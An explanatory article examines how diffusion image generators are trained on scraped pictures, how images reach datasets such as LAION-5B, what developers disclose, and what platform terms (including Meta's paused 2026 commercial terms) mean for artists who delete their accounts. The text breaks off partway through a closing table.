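# Artists' consent and the training of image generators on public images: what leaving a platform changes

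## How image generators learn from pictures, and what consent would mean

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures, usually from a written description. Most of the leading ones are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and they make new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it. They learn from a training set, a collection of images, usually captioned, that can number in the hundreds of millions. Developers have taken many of those images from public web pages without asking the people who made them. Artists have responded with lawsuits and protests, and in autumn 2026 some began to leave Instagram and Facebook, as BNN Bloomberg's *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026) describes. Whether leaving accomplishes anything depends partly on what training does with a picture and partly on what the artist wanted to achieve.

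### One training step

Suppose a training set contains a watercolour of a fox, captioned "a fox asleep under a hedge". A computer stores the watercolour as a long list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each point. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) rescales such numbers to lie between −1 and 1 and defines a thousand levels of noise. Level 1 adds a barely visible grain, and by level 1,000 almost nothing of the picture remains.

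The software picks a noise level at random, say 250. For every number in the picture, it draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, then mixes the two lists. With Ho and colleagues' settings, level 250 multiplies the picture by about 0.72 and the noise by about 0.69 before adding them, so a point on the fox's back with a value of 0.60 and a noise draw of −1.00 becomes −0.26. A neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes the mixture, the noise level and the caption and produces an estimate of the noise. If the estimate for that one point is −0.70, the error is 0.30 and the squared error is 0.09. The software adds up the squared errors over the whole picture, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the total, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the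 process with other pictures.

The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is the expected squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t,\;c\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

$x_0$ is the clean picture, $c$ its caption, $t$ the noise level and $\epsilon$ the list of random numbers that make up the noise. $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and $\epsilon_\theta$ for its guess with those weights. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of the mixture. It falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. At level 250 it is about 0.52, whose square root gives the 0.72 above. The double bars with the small 2 mean "square each difference and add up the squares". $\mathbb{E}$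 means the average over captioned pictures, draws of noise and noise levels.

Ho and colleagues' formula does not include a caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) added one in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and they also ran the procedure on a compressed version of each picture to save computing time. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, report that most leading systems now use a variant called flow matching, in which the network typically predicts the noise minus the picture. The change matters little here because, as *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out, anyone who has the noisy mixture and one of the three quantities (noise, clean picture, or the difference between them) can calculate the other two.

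The network cannot recover the exact noise from one noisy picture, because many combinations of picture and noise would give the same mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, under a squared loss, the best possible output is the average of all the noise that could have been there, given the mixture. Estimating that average well requires information about what pictures usually look like, both in general and with this caption. The model learns a little of this from the fox, and its weights end up very slightly better at telling fur, hedges and watercolour edges from random speckle.

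One picture of a fox changes the model very slightly, because the model trains on so many others. In their baseline experiments, Zeng and colleagues combined 168 million images and trained for 500,000 steps with 512 images in each, so the average picture was used about one and a half times. How often a picture is used doesn't show how much it affects the result, which is harder to establish. The researchers also used another AI model to write a one-paragraph caption for every image, so a picture can be used in training without the artist's name.

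To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and a caption. It has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats these steps. Ho and colleagues repeated them a thousand times. The program does not access any training pictures during this process.

### What the finished model contains

After training, the developer keeps or publishes the weights. These are a file of numbers, and nobody can open it and find the picture of the fox. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, a law firm's commentary on an English copyright case, reports expert evidence that one dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion came to about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a 3.44-gigabyte download. That is roughly one byte of model for every 64,000 bytes of pictures, and no known compression method could fit the whole collection into that space.

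The ratio is only an average, and a model may use its capacity unevenly. A file of 3.44 gigabytes has room for more than 30,000 ordinary web images of 100 kilobytes each, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out that training has stored some pictures almost exactly and kept only a faint general trace of the rest. Experiments are needed to show whether this kind of memorisation happens, and to which pictures.

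In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the claim that Getty Images, a picture agency, had brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. She found that the model stores none of Getty's works and that its weights are, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty had not argued otherwise. According to Faegre Drinker's *First major judgment on how UK copyright law applies to artificial intelligence* (2025), it argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright had it happened in Britain, not that the weights held copies. The two sides were therefore not disputing whether someone could get a particular picture back, and the case does not settle that question. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that the judgment also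 found that early versions of the model frequently produced watermarks because of memorisation. Watermarks are a special case, because the same mark appears on a great many pictures and a one-off watercolour is not repeated in that way, but they show that something quite specific can survive training and reappear in the output. Getty has gone to the Court of Appeal, though Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns in its title against expecting too much from that.

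### What artists are asking for

Artists who object to this training often speak of consent, a word that covers several demands. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 designers, writers and programmers, organises the subject around consent, credit and compensation. Monica Boța-Moisin grouped these three in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. For an artist deciding whether to leave a platform, it helps to distinguish two kinds of consent. The artist may want developers to ask permission before they use anything, or may want only a right to refuse, which developers can respect without contacting the artist. Payment and credit are separate demands. A state could impose a levy on AI companies and pay artists from it without asking any of them, and a developer could publish a full list of contributors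 without paying anyone.

Artists disagree about what they want from developers. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports on a survey that asked about 250 respondents what compensation would be fair. Of these, 22% wanted none as long as nobody used the model for profit, and 20% would donate their work freely. About a third chose a flat fee or some form of revenue share, and a tenth rejected every option. Agreement was much wider on disclosure, with 81% saying that developers should have to reveal in detail which images they train on. Artists with different wishes could all have reason to want this, since an artist who does not know whether a model was trained on their work cannot charge for it, ask for credit or check whether a refusal worked. This information is often missing. Zeng and colleagues note that the developers of many leading models with public weights do not disclose even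 the sources or size of their training sets.

A consent scheme can be opt-in, where developers may use a work only after its author agrees, or opt-out, where they may use it unless the author objects. Most people never act under either scheme, so developers may not use their work under an opt-in but may use it under an opt-out. The two would give the same result if every artist knew about the scheme and acted on it.

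In an invented population of 1,000 artists, 600 would rather stay out of training, 400 do not mind, and one in ten of each group acts on their preference. With an opt-out, 60 artists remove their work and developers train on the work of the other 940, including 540 who did not want it. With an opt-in, 40 artists sign up and developers lose the work of 360 others who would have said yes. The default alone changes the number of artists in the training set from 940 to 40. A defender of opt-outs can fairly say that the missing 360 are a real loss. But an opt-out includes unwilling artists, some of whom never heard of the scheme, and leaves each artist to find each developer. An opt-in leaves out willing artists instead, and the company that wants the pictures has to do the asking.

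One participant in the interviews behind *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, said that being offered an opt-out now would not help, because developers could not be relied on to honour it. Another would have found a model trained on a consensual dataset more ethical, and compared it to using a template its maker has released for everyone rather than tracing a fellow artist's drawing. To the first artist, deleting an account may look like the only refusal that does not depend on a developer's good faith, but it brings no fee or credit.

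### Three harms that leaving may affect differently

Artists also describe different kinds of injury, which people tend to confuse. One is the use of a picture in training, which many artists consider wrong whatever the model later produces. Even if the model never produces anything resembling the fox, its painter still had no say in whether the picture was used.

A generator can also imitate an artist's style, depicting a new subject without copying any single picture. Kyi and colleagues distinguish the content of a work, meaning the objects and ideas in it, from its style, the way the artist expresses them. Artists are divided over who should own such imitations. In the *When Algorithms Meet Artists* survey, 44% agreed that AI work in an artist's style should count as that artist's property, and 36% disagreed.

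The third harm happens in the market, when somebody impersonates or undersells the artist. Matty Burnham, a British watercolourist, told CNN that in 2024 he found a Pinterest account making AI versions of his paintings and listing them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting, adds the case of the artist Andrew Scott. Strangers turned his work into AI videos, one of them with more than 50 million views, and the account carried on after he complained. Artists can also be undersold without being impersonated. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) cites research by Lu in which clients offered lower rates because images could be generated quickly, and freelancers and people early in their careers suffered most.

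These harms can occur separately. An artist's pictures might be in every training set without the artist ever losing a commission. A client who pays less because generated pictures are cheap will do so whether or not the generator learned from that artist. An impersonator may not need a model trained on the victim's work either, since many generators accept a reference image, which the user supplies as an example to follow, and one saved copy of the fox would do. The reports on Burnham and Scott do not establish which method the culprits used. So an artist might still be copied after keeping every picture out of every training set.

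Leaving a platform affects these harms in different ways. It may keep an artist's later pictures out of the platform's own training, and it may remove a page where others would have collected the earlier ones. It does less to prevent imitation if copies of the work are already widespread. In the market, leaving could both help and hurt the artist, because an impersonator would have fewer new originals to take but customers would have one fewer place to find the real artist.

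The effect of leaving a platform is the difference between two versions of the same artist with the same past, one who keeps the account and one who deletes it today. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) ask what a model would have produced if a given source of training data had never existed, instead of judging influence by visual resemblance. Leaving achieves less than that, because deleting an account does not remove copies that others have already made. How, then, would the two cases differ in the models that already exist, in the models that developers train from now on, and in the market for the artist's work?

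## How a public image reaches a training set

Deleting an account can keep a picture out of a future model only if the developer has not already collected it, from that account or from anywhere else. Collecting pictures often takes months, and a picture can be excluded at several points during that process. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned images that the non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Companies disclose much less about their current image collections, but the methods they do disclose broadly resemble LAION's.

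### From a web page to a captioned picture

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and records their contents. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that some AI companies run their own crawlers, while others rely on outside ones such as Common Crawl's. Common Crawl is a public web archive that dates back to 2008. About once a month it publishes a snapshot, a copy of the pages as they stood when its crawler visited. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a snapshot at that time held around 3 billion pages.

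Suppose the watercolour of the fox is on the artist's portfolio site when the crawler visits in March. The stored page includes the address of the image file and may include alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, such as "a fox asleep under a hedge". LAION's software searched Common Crawl's records and copied each image address with its alt text. It ignored images without alt text, so describing a picture for blind visitors also made it more useful for training.

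LAION now had addresses and captions but no pictures. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images from the sites that hosted them, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together they could process roughly 290 to 430 million links a day. At that rate, 50 billion images would have taken four to six months, which roughly fits the team's dates of September 2021 to January 2022. If the artist took the fox picture down after the crawler's visit but before one of these computers tried to download it, the download failed and the picture dropped out, even though the snapshot still held its address.

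### What the filters removed

The software discarded images under 5 kilobytes, alt texts under five characters, and files that were very large, redundant or possibly malicious. Most finished illustrations would pass these checks. The largest cut came from comparing each picture with its caption.

For this LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained it so that a picture and a fitting description produce lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

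$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ is the picture's list and $v$ is the caption's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the picture's list is (1, 0) and the caption's is (3, 9), the top is 3, the lengths are 1 and about 9.49, and the similarity is 0.32. If the caption's list is (2, 9) instead, the similarity falls to 0.22.

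LAION scored each pair of image and caption on how well the words fitted the picture, and kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. The same watercolour might pass with the caption "a fox asleep under a hedge" and fail with "IMG_2043". This filter removed around 90% of the 50 billion images. The score did not depend on who had made the picture or whether they agreed to its use.

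LAION considered consent in a limited way. Schuhmann and colleagues notified nobody individually, but they reasoned that users had consented to the crawling of their sites because the crawling followed the instructions that websites leave for crawlers. This reasoning is strongest when the artist runs the website and much weaker when a fan has reposted the picture, because then the only instructions come from somebody else's site.

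LAION tried to filter out illegal images, but it labelled most other unsuitable material rather than removing it, and left users of the list to decide what to do with it. It marked 3% of images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. It also scored each image on how likely it was to carry a watermark. A watermark did not keep a picture off the list, but a developer could use the score to exclude it.

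Many duplicates also remained in LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million, about 12% of the list. Removing duplicates would make a much-copied picture appear less often, but would normally leave one copy.

Developers then chose what they needed. The table uses Schuhmann and colleagues' figures. The last three rows are separate selections from LAION-5B and can overlap.

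| Collection | Images | Share of the original 50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Images found through Common Crawl | about 50 billion | 100% |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 12% |
| English captions only | 2.32 billion | 4.6% |
| High-resolution selection | 170 million | 0.34% |
| "Aesthetic" selection | 120 million | 0.24% |

Stable Diffusion's developers used all three selections. The aesthetic selection was made with a simple program that scored images by how attractive people were likely to find them. Only about one image in 400 was included, but a polished watercolour was presumably more likely to be included than a shop's photograph of a washing machine.

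Some developers also replace the captions with ones written by a model, as Zeng and colleagues did. These developers have less reason to discard a picture because its alt text is poor or missing, which weakens an accidental protection for such pictures.

### Why it matters that LAION listed addresses

LAION published the address of each image, its alt text, its size and its scores. It did not publish the images themselves or keep copies of those it had downloaded for filtering. Anyone who wanted to train on LAION-5B had to download the images again from the original sites. Schuhmann and colleagues supplied a tool for this and estimated that ten machines could download all the images in a week.

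This gave artists a second chance to remove a picture. If the fox disappeared from the artist's site after LAION had listed it, later downloaders would find a dead link. Schuhmann and colleagues therefore advised people who wanted to withdraw consent to ask the hosting site to delete the content, saying it would then drop out of LAION-5B automatically. This works for later downloads, but a developer who had downloaded the listed images in the list's first week would still have a copy.

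In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contained only links, and it took LAION-5B offline. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against lists from its partners, and that the new version holds 5.5 billion pairs of image links and text. The removed links account for almost none of the difference in size between the two versions.

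People with older copies could compare them with the new list and delete whatever was missing from it, but LAION could not do this for them. The Stanford researchers also recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. So even when the material was suspected to be criminal, cleaning up existing copies depended on whoever held them, and an artist who wants legal artwork removed has much less leverage.

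### What developers disclose about their images now

In 2022 an artist could search LAION's list by description to see whether it included a particular picture. The developers of today's leading generators tell artists much less about their training images. European Union law requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, tracks these summaries. In early December 2026 AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which AIAL had found none. Those 46 included Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google had been more open about the first version of Imagen, confirming that it used LAION data.

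Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of scraping. Microsoft used more than a billion images, some of which it obtained from other companies. Its search crawler, Bingbot, collected web images and their alt text from February 2024 to May 2026. Microsoft then removed duplicates, filtered for watermarks, quality and appearance, and had other models write many new captions. Microsoft describes the crawl as "skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and hosts" but does not name them. Artists can therefore tell that social platforms were a major source of images for this model, but not whether leaving a particular one would have made a difference.

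Midjourney discloses less about its training data. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), which California law requires, says the data includes content crawled from the public web and that the company began collecting in 2022. In the European counterpart, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Midjourney withholds the names of its crawlers, citing confidentiality. When asked for the most relevant domains, it lists .com, .org and .net.

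The origin of most of the training images for FLUX 3, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, is unknown. In its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the company reports more than a billion images. It says that nobody crawled the web on its behalf and that it acquired data from third parties under confidential agreements. Those suppliers may have licensed the images from artists, scraped them or bought them from someone else, and an outsider cannot tell which. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) rated the summary's section on private data 36% for completeness.

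Meta's image generator, Muse Image, draws on public Instagram and Facebook posts, which Meta can use without scraping because it runs both platforms. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows that the company also used crawlers and third-party data, but it names no websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* is similarly general, dividing the data into publicly available information, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

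A developer can assemble more than a billion training images without mass crawling. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports a collection of that size for its Firefly Image Model 5. The company says it used OpenImages, a public dataset of permissively licensed pictures, licensed other images, and searched sites including Flickr for works in the public domain.

Artists learn very little from the size figures, because the highest box on the European form is "more than 1 billion", so a developer with 1.1 billion images ticks the same box as one with 50 billion. The lack of dates and addresses is a more serious gap. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not identify the version. With the version, an artist could at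 least check whether a page was in that snapshot.

### One picture in seven places

Suppose the painter of the fox posts the picture on Instagram, on a portfolio site and in an online print shop. The children's magazine that commissioned it puts it on its own website. Three fans save it and upload it again, one to Pinterest, one to a blog and one to a forum. There are now seven copies on the public web. The artist can take down the first three but can only ask other people to remove the other four.

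Deleting the Instagram account removes one of the seven copies, along with any shares within Instagram that only pointed to the original post. Screenshots and new uploads remain because they are separate files with their own addresses.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a crawler finds all seven copies and each has a 12% chance of surviving the filters, which was about the average for LAION-5B. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy gets through is:

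$$P=1-(1-0.12)^7\approx 0.59$$

Deleting the Instagram copy lowers the exponent to 6 and the probability to 54%. If the artist also removes the portfolio page and the shop listing, the probability falls to 40%, but the artist can no longer sell through that listing. If the Instagram post had been the only copy, deleting it would have cut the probability from 12% to zero.

The calculation assumes that every copy is equally exposed, which is unlikely. Suppose the social post has a 50% chance of getting through and each of the other copies has a 5% chance. Deleting the account would then lower the overall probability from 63% to 26%. Microsoft's remark about large social platforms makes this version plausible for some developers. The chances also aren't independent, since a picture that scores well for appearance will do so wherever it is. Still, both versions suggest that an artist whose work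 exists mainly on one account has more to gain from deleting that account than an artist whose work has already spread.

The date of the deletion matters as much as the number of copies. The next table follows only the Instagram copy through a process like LAION's and assumes the file becomes unavailable as soon as the account is deleted. The artist posts the fox on 1 March. A crawler records the page on 10 March, and in May a dataset builder fetches the picture, scores it and lists its address. Developer A downloads the listed pictures in August, and Developer B downloads them in November.

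| When the artist deletes the account | What happens to this copy |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The crawler never finds it. |
| April | The snapshot holds its address, but the dataset builder cannot fetch it and does not list it. |
| June | The list contains a dead link, and neither developer gets the picture. |
| September | Developer A has the picture and Developer B does not. |
| December | Both developers have it. |

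A company that runs its own crawler may save the picture when it first finds the page, and the artist can't undo that by taking the picture down later. The artists who began leaving Instagram and Facebook in autumn 2026 were also too late to affect the data collected for several current models. Microsoft stopped collecting data for MAI-Image-2.6 in May, Meta's data for Muse Image runs to April, and Black Forest Labs acquired its last datasets for FLUX 3 in June.

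Whether artists left in time for the next generation of models depends partly on whether companies collect fresh data or reuse what they have. None of these three companies promises in its summary to discard pictures whose pages have since disappeared. Old material can stay in use for years. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model that reads images but writes only text, dates the crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the oldest data presumably came from someone else's archive.

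### What keeps a picture out of reach

A crawler that doesn't log in can't see posts shown only to logged-in users. Microsoft and OpenAI say their crawlers stay out of password-protected pages and don't get around paywalls or captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Other scrapers may behave differently, and their operators could open accounts to get past a login. Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary.

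A private account gives stronger protection against outsiders, since only approved followers can see the pictures. But a follower could still save the fox picture and post it publicly, or give it directly to an AI company. Midjourney says that it trains on data its users provide, so uploading the picture as a reference image might put it in a future training set, even if no crawler has ever downloaded it.

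A dead link protects a picture only from developers who work from a list of addresses and have not yet downloaded the file. Schuhmann and colleagues did not guarantee that the addresses in LAION-5B would keep working, and it is unclear how many have stopped since. A dead link also does not help if the list includes another copy of the picture, such as one on a fan's blog.

Taking a picture down keeps it out of a training set if the artist acts before anyone collects it and no other copy is accessible. This could happen with a sketch that was online for only an afternoon, or with a little-known artist's work that nobody had reposted. Pictures the artist has not yet posted anywhere have the best chance of staying out, though an illustrator who sells them to a magazine with a public website will lose some of that protection when the magazine publishes them.

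## What platforms may do with posted images, and what deletion reaches

Users of a social platform accept its terms when they open an account, whereas a crawler collects pictures without any agreement with the people who made them. The platform's terms let the company use what people post, and they affect what it may keep after an artist leaves.

### What an artist grants by posting

An artist who posts a picture keeps the copyright but gives the platform a licence, which is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe it. Platforms need this licence to work. To show the picture to a follower, for example, Instagram has to copy the file, shrink it and send it to a phone. Under Meta's *Terms of Service*, users don't pay money for this service, and businesses pay Meta to show those users advertisements.

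Meta asks for a "non-exclusive, transferable, sub-licensable, royalty-free, and worldwide" licence, wording it has used for years. Non-exclusive means the artist can still sell the picture or license it to someone else, and royalty-free means Meta owes nothing for using it. Transferable means Meta could pass the licence to another company, such as one that bought Instagram. Sub-licensable means Meta can let others use the picture without asking the artist again. The licence covers copying, modifying and displaying the picture and making derivative works from it, within the artist's privacy settings.

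That list doesn't mention AI training. Meta can argue that the general words cover training because it is a form of copying and use. An artist who joined Instagram in 2012 can reply that they agreed to have their pictures shown to people, years before anyone sold an image generator. Meta's privacy policy is more explicit. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, says the July 2026 policy covers training AI models on users' posts, both for Meta and for third parties, and that the policy doesn't identify those third parties. Users in the EU and the UK can object to the training, but users in Ukraine cannot, according to *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* (2026).

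A fan who uploads the fox picture cannot license it, because the copyright belongs to someone else. Platforms make users promise that they hold the necessary rights, but the file doesn't show whether they do, so the picture may end up in training anyway. An artist can, however, give permission through someone they hire. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* for Meta's Commercial Terms, the licence that businesses give extends to content an agency or service provider posts on their behalf. An illustrator who pays someone to run a Facebook page has therefore licensed the pictures on it, even if the illustrator never uses Facebook.

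### When the licence ends

Meta's licence ends when the content "is deleted from our systems", which may be well after the artist deletes the post. Meta's privacy policy allows up to 90 days for deletion and up to another 90 to clear backups, and Meta can keep material longer for legal or safety reasons. If other users have shared the picture on the platform, the licence also continues until they delete their copies.

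These rules work reasonably well for a photograph on a profile page but are much harder to apply to a copy in a training set, for which the terms have no separate rule. An artist could argue that Meta has to delete that copy along with the rest. Meta could argue that the content is still on its systems, so the licence continues.

Ending a licence normally stops only future uses. If Meta had a valid licence when it trained a model on the fox in April, that training does not become an infringement when the artist leaves in October.

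Other platforms ask for similar permissions but limit them differently. The table uses terms that took effect between November 2024 and November 2025.

| Platform | Use of posts | Own AI training | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Broad, within the user's privacy settings | Public posts | Licence ends once Meta has removed the content, unless others have shared it |
| X | "For any purpose" | Named in the terms | The section containing the licence continues after the account closes |
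| Pinterest | To operate and develop Pinterest | Yes, with an opt-out | Pinterest may keep archive copies, and other users keep what they saved |
| LinkedIn | Broad | Profiles and public posts, with an opt-out | Licence ends, except for material that others copied or reshared |

All four companies can sublicense posted images. Pinterest's limit on the purposes of use looks like the best protection here, since it would be hard to describe selling the fox to an unrelated AI company as operating Pinterest. The limit does little to restrict what Pinterest itself does with images. Pinterest has an image generator, Canvas, and its 2025 policy update covered pictures that users had saved at any time in the past. Much of what people save there is other people's work, so an artist with no Pinterest account may have more pictures on the site than many artists with accounts.

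A platform can start training on existing users' content long after they joined. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* describes how LinkedIn, which was already training on profiles and public posts elsewhere, extended this to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, with a manual opt-out.

### Deals that pass posts to other developers

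The right to sublicense allows a platform to supply pictures to an AI company that has never dealt with the artist. X reserves the right to make posts available to other companies, and since November 2024 its privacy policy has said that some recipients may train their own AI models on users' data unless the user opts out. The AI company xAI, which develops the image-generating chatbot Grok, bought X in 2025. Reddit has sold access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, though most of that material is text.

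For illustrators, the more worrying case is Tumblr, a blogging site that many of them use as a portfolio. In February 2024, 404 Media reported that its owner, Automattic, was preparing deals with OpenAI and Midjourney. An internal message described a collection of public posts from 2014 to 2023. Staff had found that it wrongly included private posts and posts from deleted or suspended blogs. It was unclear whether Automattic had sent any of this to the AI companies, but the error shows that the company still held posts from deleted blogs in a form its staff could export.

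Automattic then introduced an opt-out and said that when people opted out later, it would ask its partners to remove those people's content from past sources and future training. X similarly requires ordinary outside developers to remove posts that users delete, and in 2025 it also banned them from using posts to train large AI models. A platform can therefore use its contracts to require customers to remove content that users delete. Artists usually cannot read these contracts and have no simple way to check whether a customer complied.

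### Meta's commercial terms in October and November 2026

In autumn 2026 Meta planned terms that would have applied to pictures on artists' own websites. On 15 October Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, reported that Meta's new Commercial Terms would take effect on 30 October. Every business account would authorise Meta to crawl websites "associated with your products or services" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms*, 2026). Meta could use what it found to develop, improve and train its products. Kubicki (*Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, 2026) points out that managing a Facebook Page or a WhatsApp channel counted as business use, so the terms also covered companies that never bought an advertisement. The Commercial Terms already in force, dated March 2024, had no crawling clause.

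Suppose the painter of the fox has an Instagram business account that links to a portfolio site. Under the planned terms, the painter would have given Meta permission to use everything on that site, including pictures the painter had left off Instagram to keep them from Meta. The clause also covered pages made available through other users' activity on Meta's platforms, which could arguably include a page that somebody else had linked to.

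Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way for a business to refuse the terms except by deleting its Meta accounts. A business that left would therefore have withheld a permission it would have granted by staying, but leaving would not necessarily have kept Meta's crawlers away. Meta already used crawlers to collect data for Muse Image, and Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Meta's denial that the terms would change how it uses crawlers.

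On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" from its terms and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the purpose was to obtain accurate information about products for sale on other websites. Lawyers whom Nieman Lab consulted thought the terms still allowed broad scraping and might override a website's robots.txt file (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*). Meta told Nieman Lab that website owners could still use robots.txt. Both could be right, since Meta could choose to obey the file while holding a contractual right to ignore it.

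Removing "train" also left room for training to be described as something else, since a company that trains a model to make advertisements is developing an advertising product. This was a realistic possibility because Meta was revising its terms for AI-generated advertisements at the same time.

On 23 October Meta moved the start date to 20 November. Cole (2026) writes in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that Meta removed the word "train" after this delay, but Nieman Lab's dated reports show that it did so a week earlier.

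The first court order came on 28 October. Mediebedriftene's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a statement from Norway's media trade association, announced that the Oslo District Court had ruled for the industry. The order stops Meta from applying the changes until a final decision on whether they are lawful. The Associated Press says 180 media companies asked for the order, while EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026), citing the association, says ten did. Also on 28 October, Stone promised to consult industry groups and said this might take until after 20 November. A Brazilian court later issued a preliminary injunction as well.

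On 30 October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. The CMA (2026) was concerned that the terms could let Meta use website content to develop its products, "including its AI features", without giving businesses a choice. Meta had deleted the word "train" two weeks earlier, so the regulator seems not to have thought the edit solved the problem. The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026) covers both Meta's existing terms and the revisions. The regulator expects to spend until January 2027 gathering its first evidence and has not reached a decision.

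On 5 November Meta took down the preview of the new terms and confirmed that it had paused them indefinitely. By then the artists' departures were only a small part of the pressure on the company, which also came from publishers, courts, regulators and two US senators. Meta could already use pictures posted publicly on Instagram or Facebook for training, and the pause does not change that.

Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that Meta had implicitly acknowledged needing permission to use creative works. Meta's request is some evidence for this, but companies also seek permission to protect themselves in case they later lose in court. Heer similarly suggested that the terms would protect Meta if judges rejected the argument that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

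### What Meta's advertising terms may already allow

Meta has paused its updated business and ad terms, but its existing terms may already permit some of what the update would allow for artists who buy advertisements. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026, Search Engine Journal) reports that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training.

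The claim about crawling is well supported. Kubicki also says Meta's Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025 allow the company to crawl advertisers' domains. In October, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) had already described the planned terms as widening rights that ad buyers had granted.

The claim about training is less certain. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*, says the new clause added training rights. The two descriptions are compatible if advertisers had already agreed to training and the new terms extended it to every other business account, but they conflict if Rijo meant that training was new for advertisers too. An artist who has paid to promote a post should assume that Meta may crawl the linked website and might also train on its contents.

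Unlike the planned terms, this permission depends on buying advertisements. An artist might be able to keep the account and avoid giving permission by never advertising. It is much less clear whether someone who advertised once can withdraw permission by stopping or by deleting the account.

### What deletion does in each place

By the time an artist deletes an account, a picture on it may exist in several forms, held by different people. The next table follows a picture that was public on Instagram for some time.

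| Where the picture is | What deleting the account does | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The live page | Removes it from view | Documented |
| Meta's servers and backups | Starts a process of up to about 180 days, with exceptions | Documented as policy, but outsiders cannot check it |
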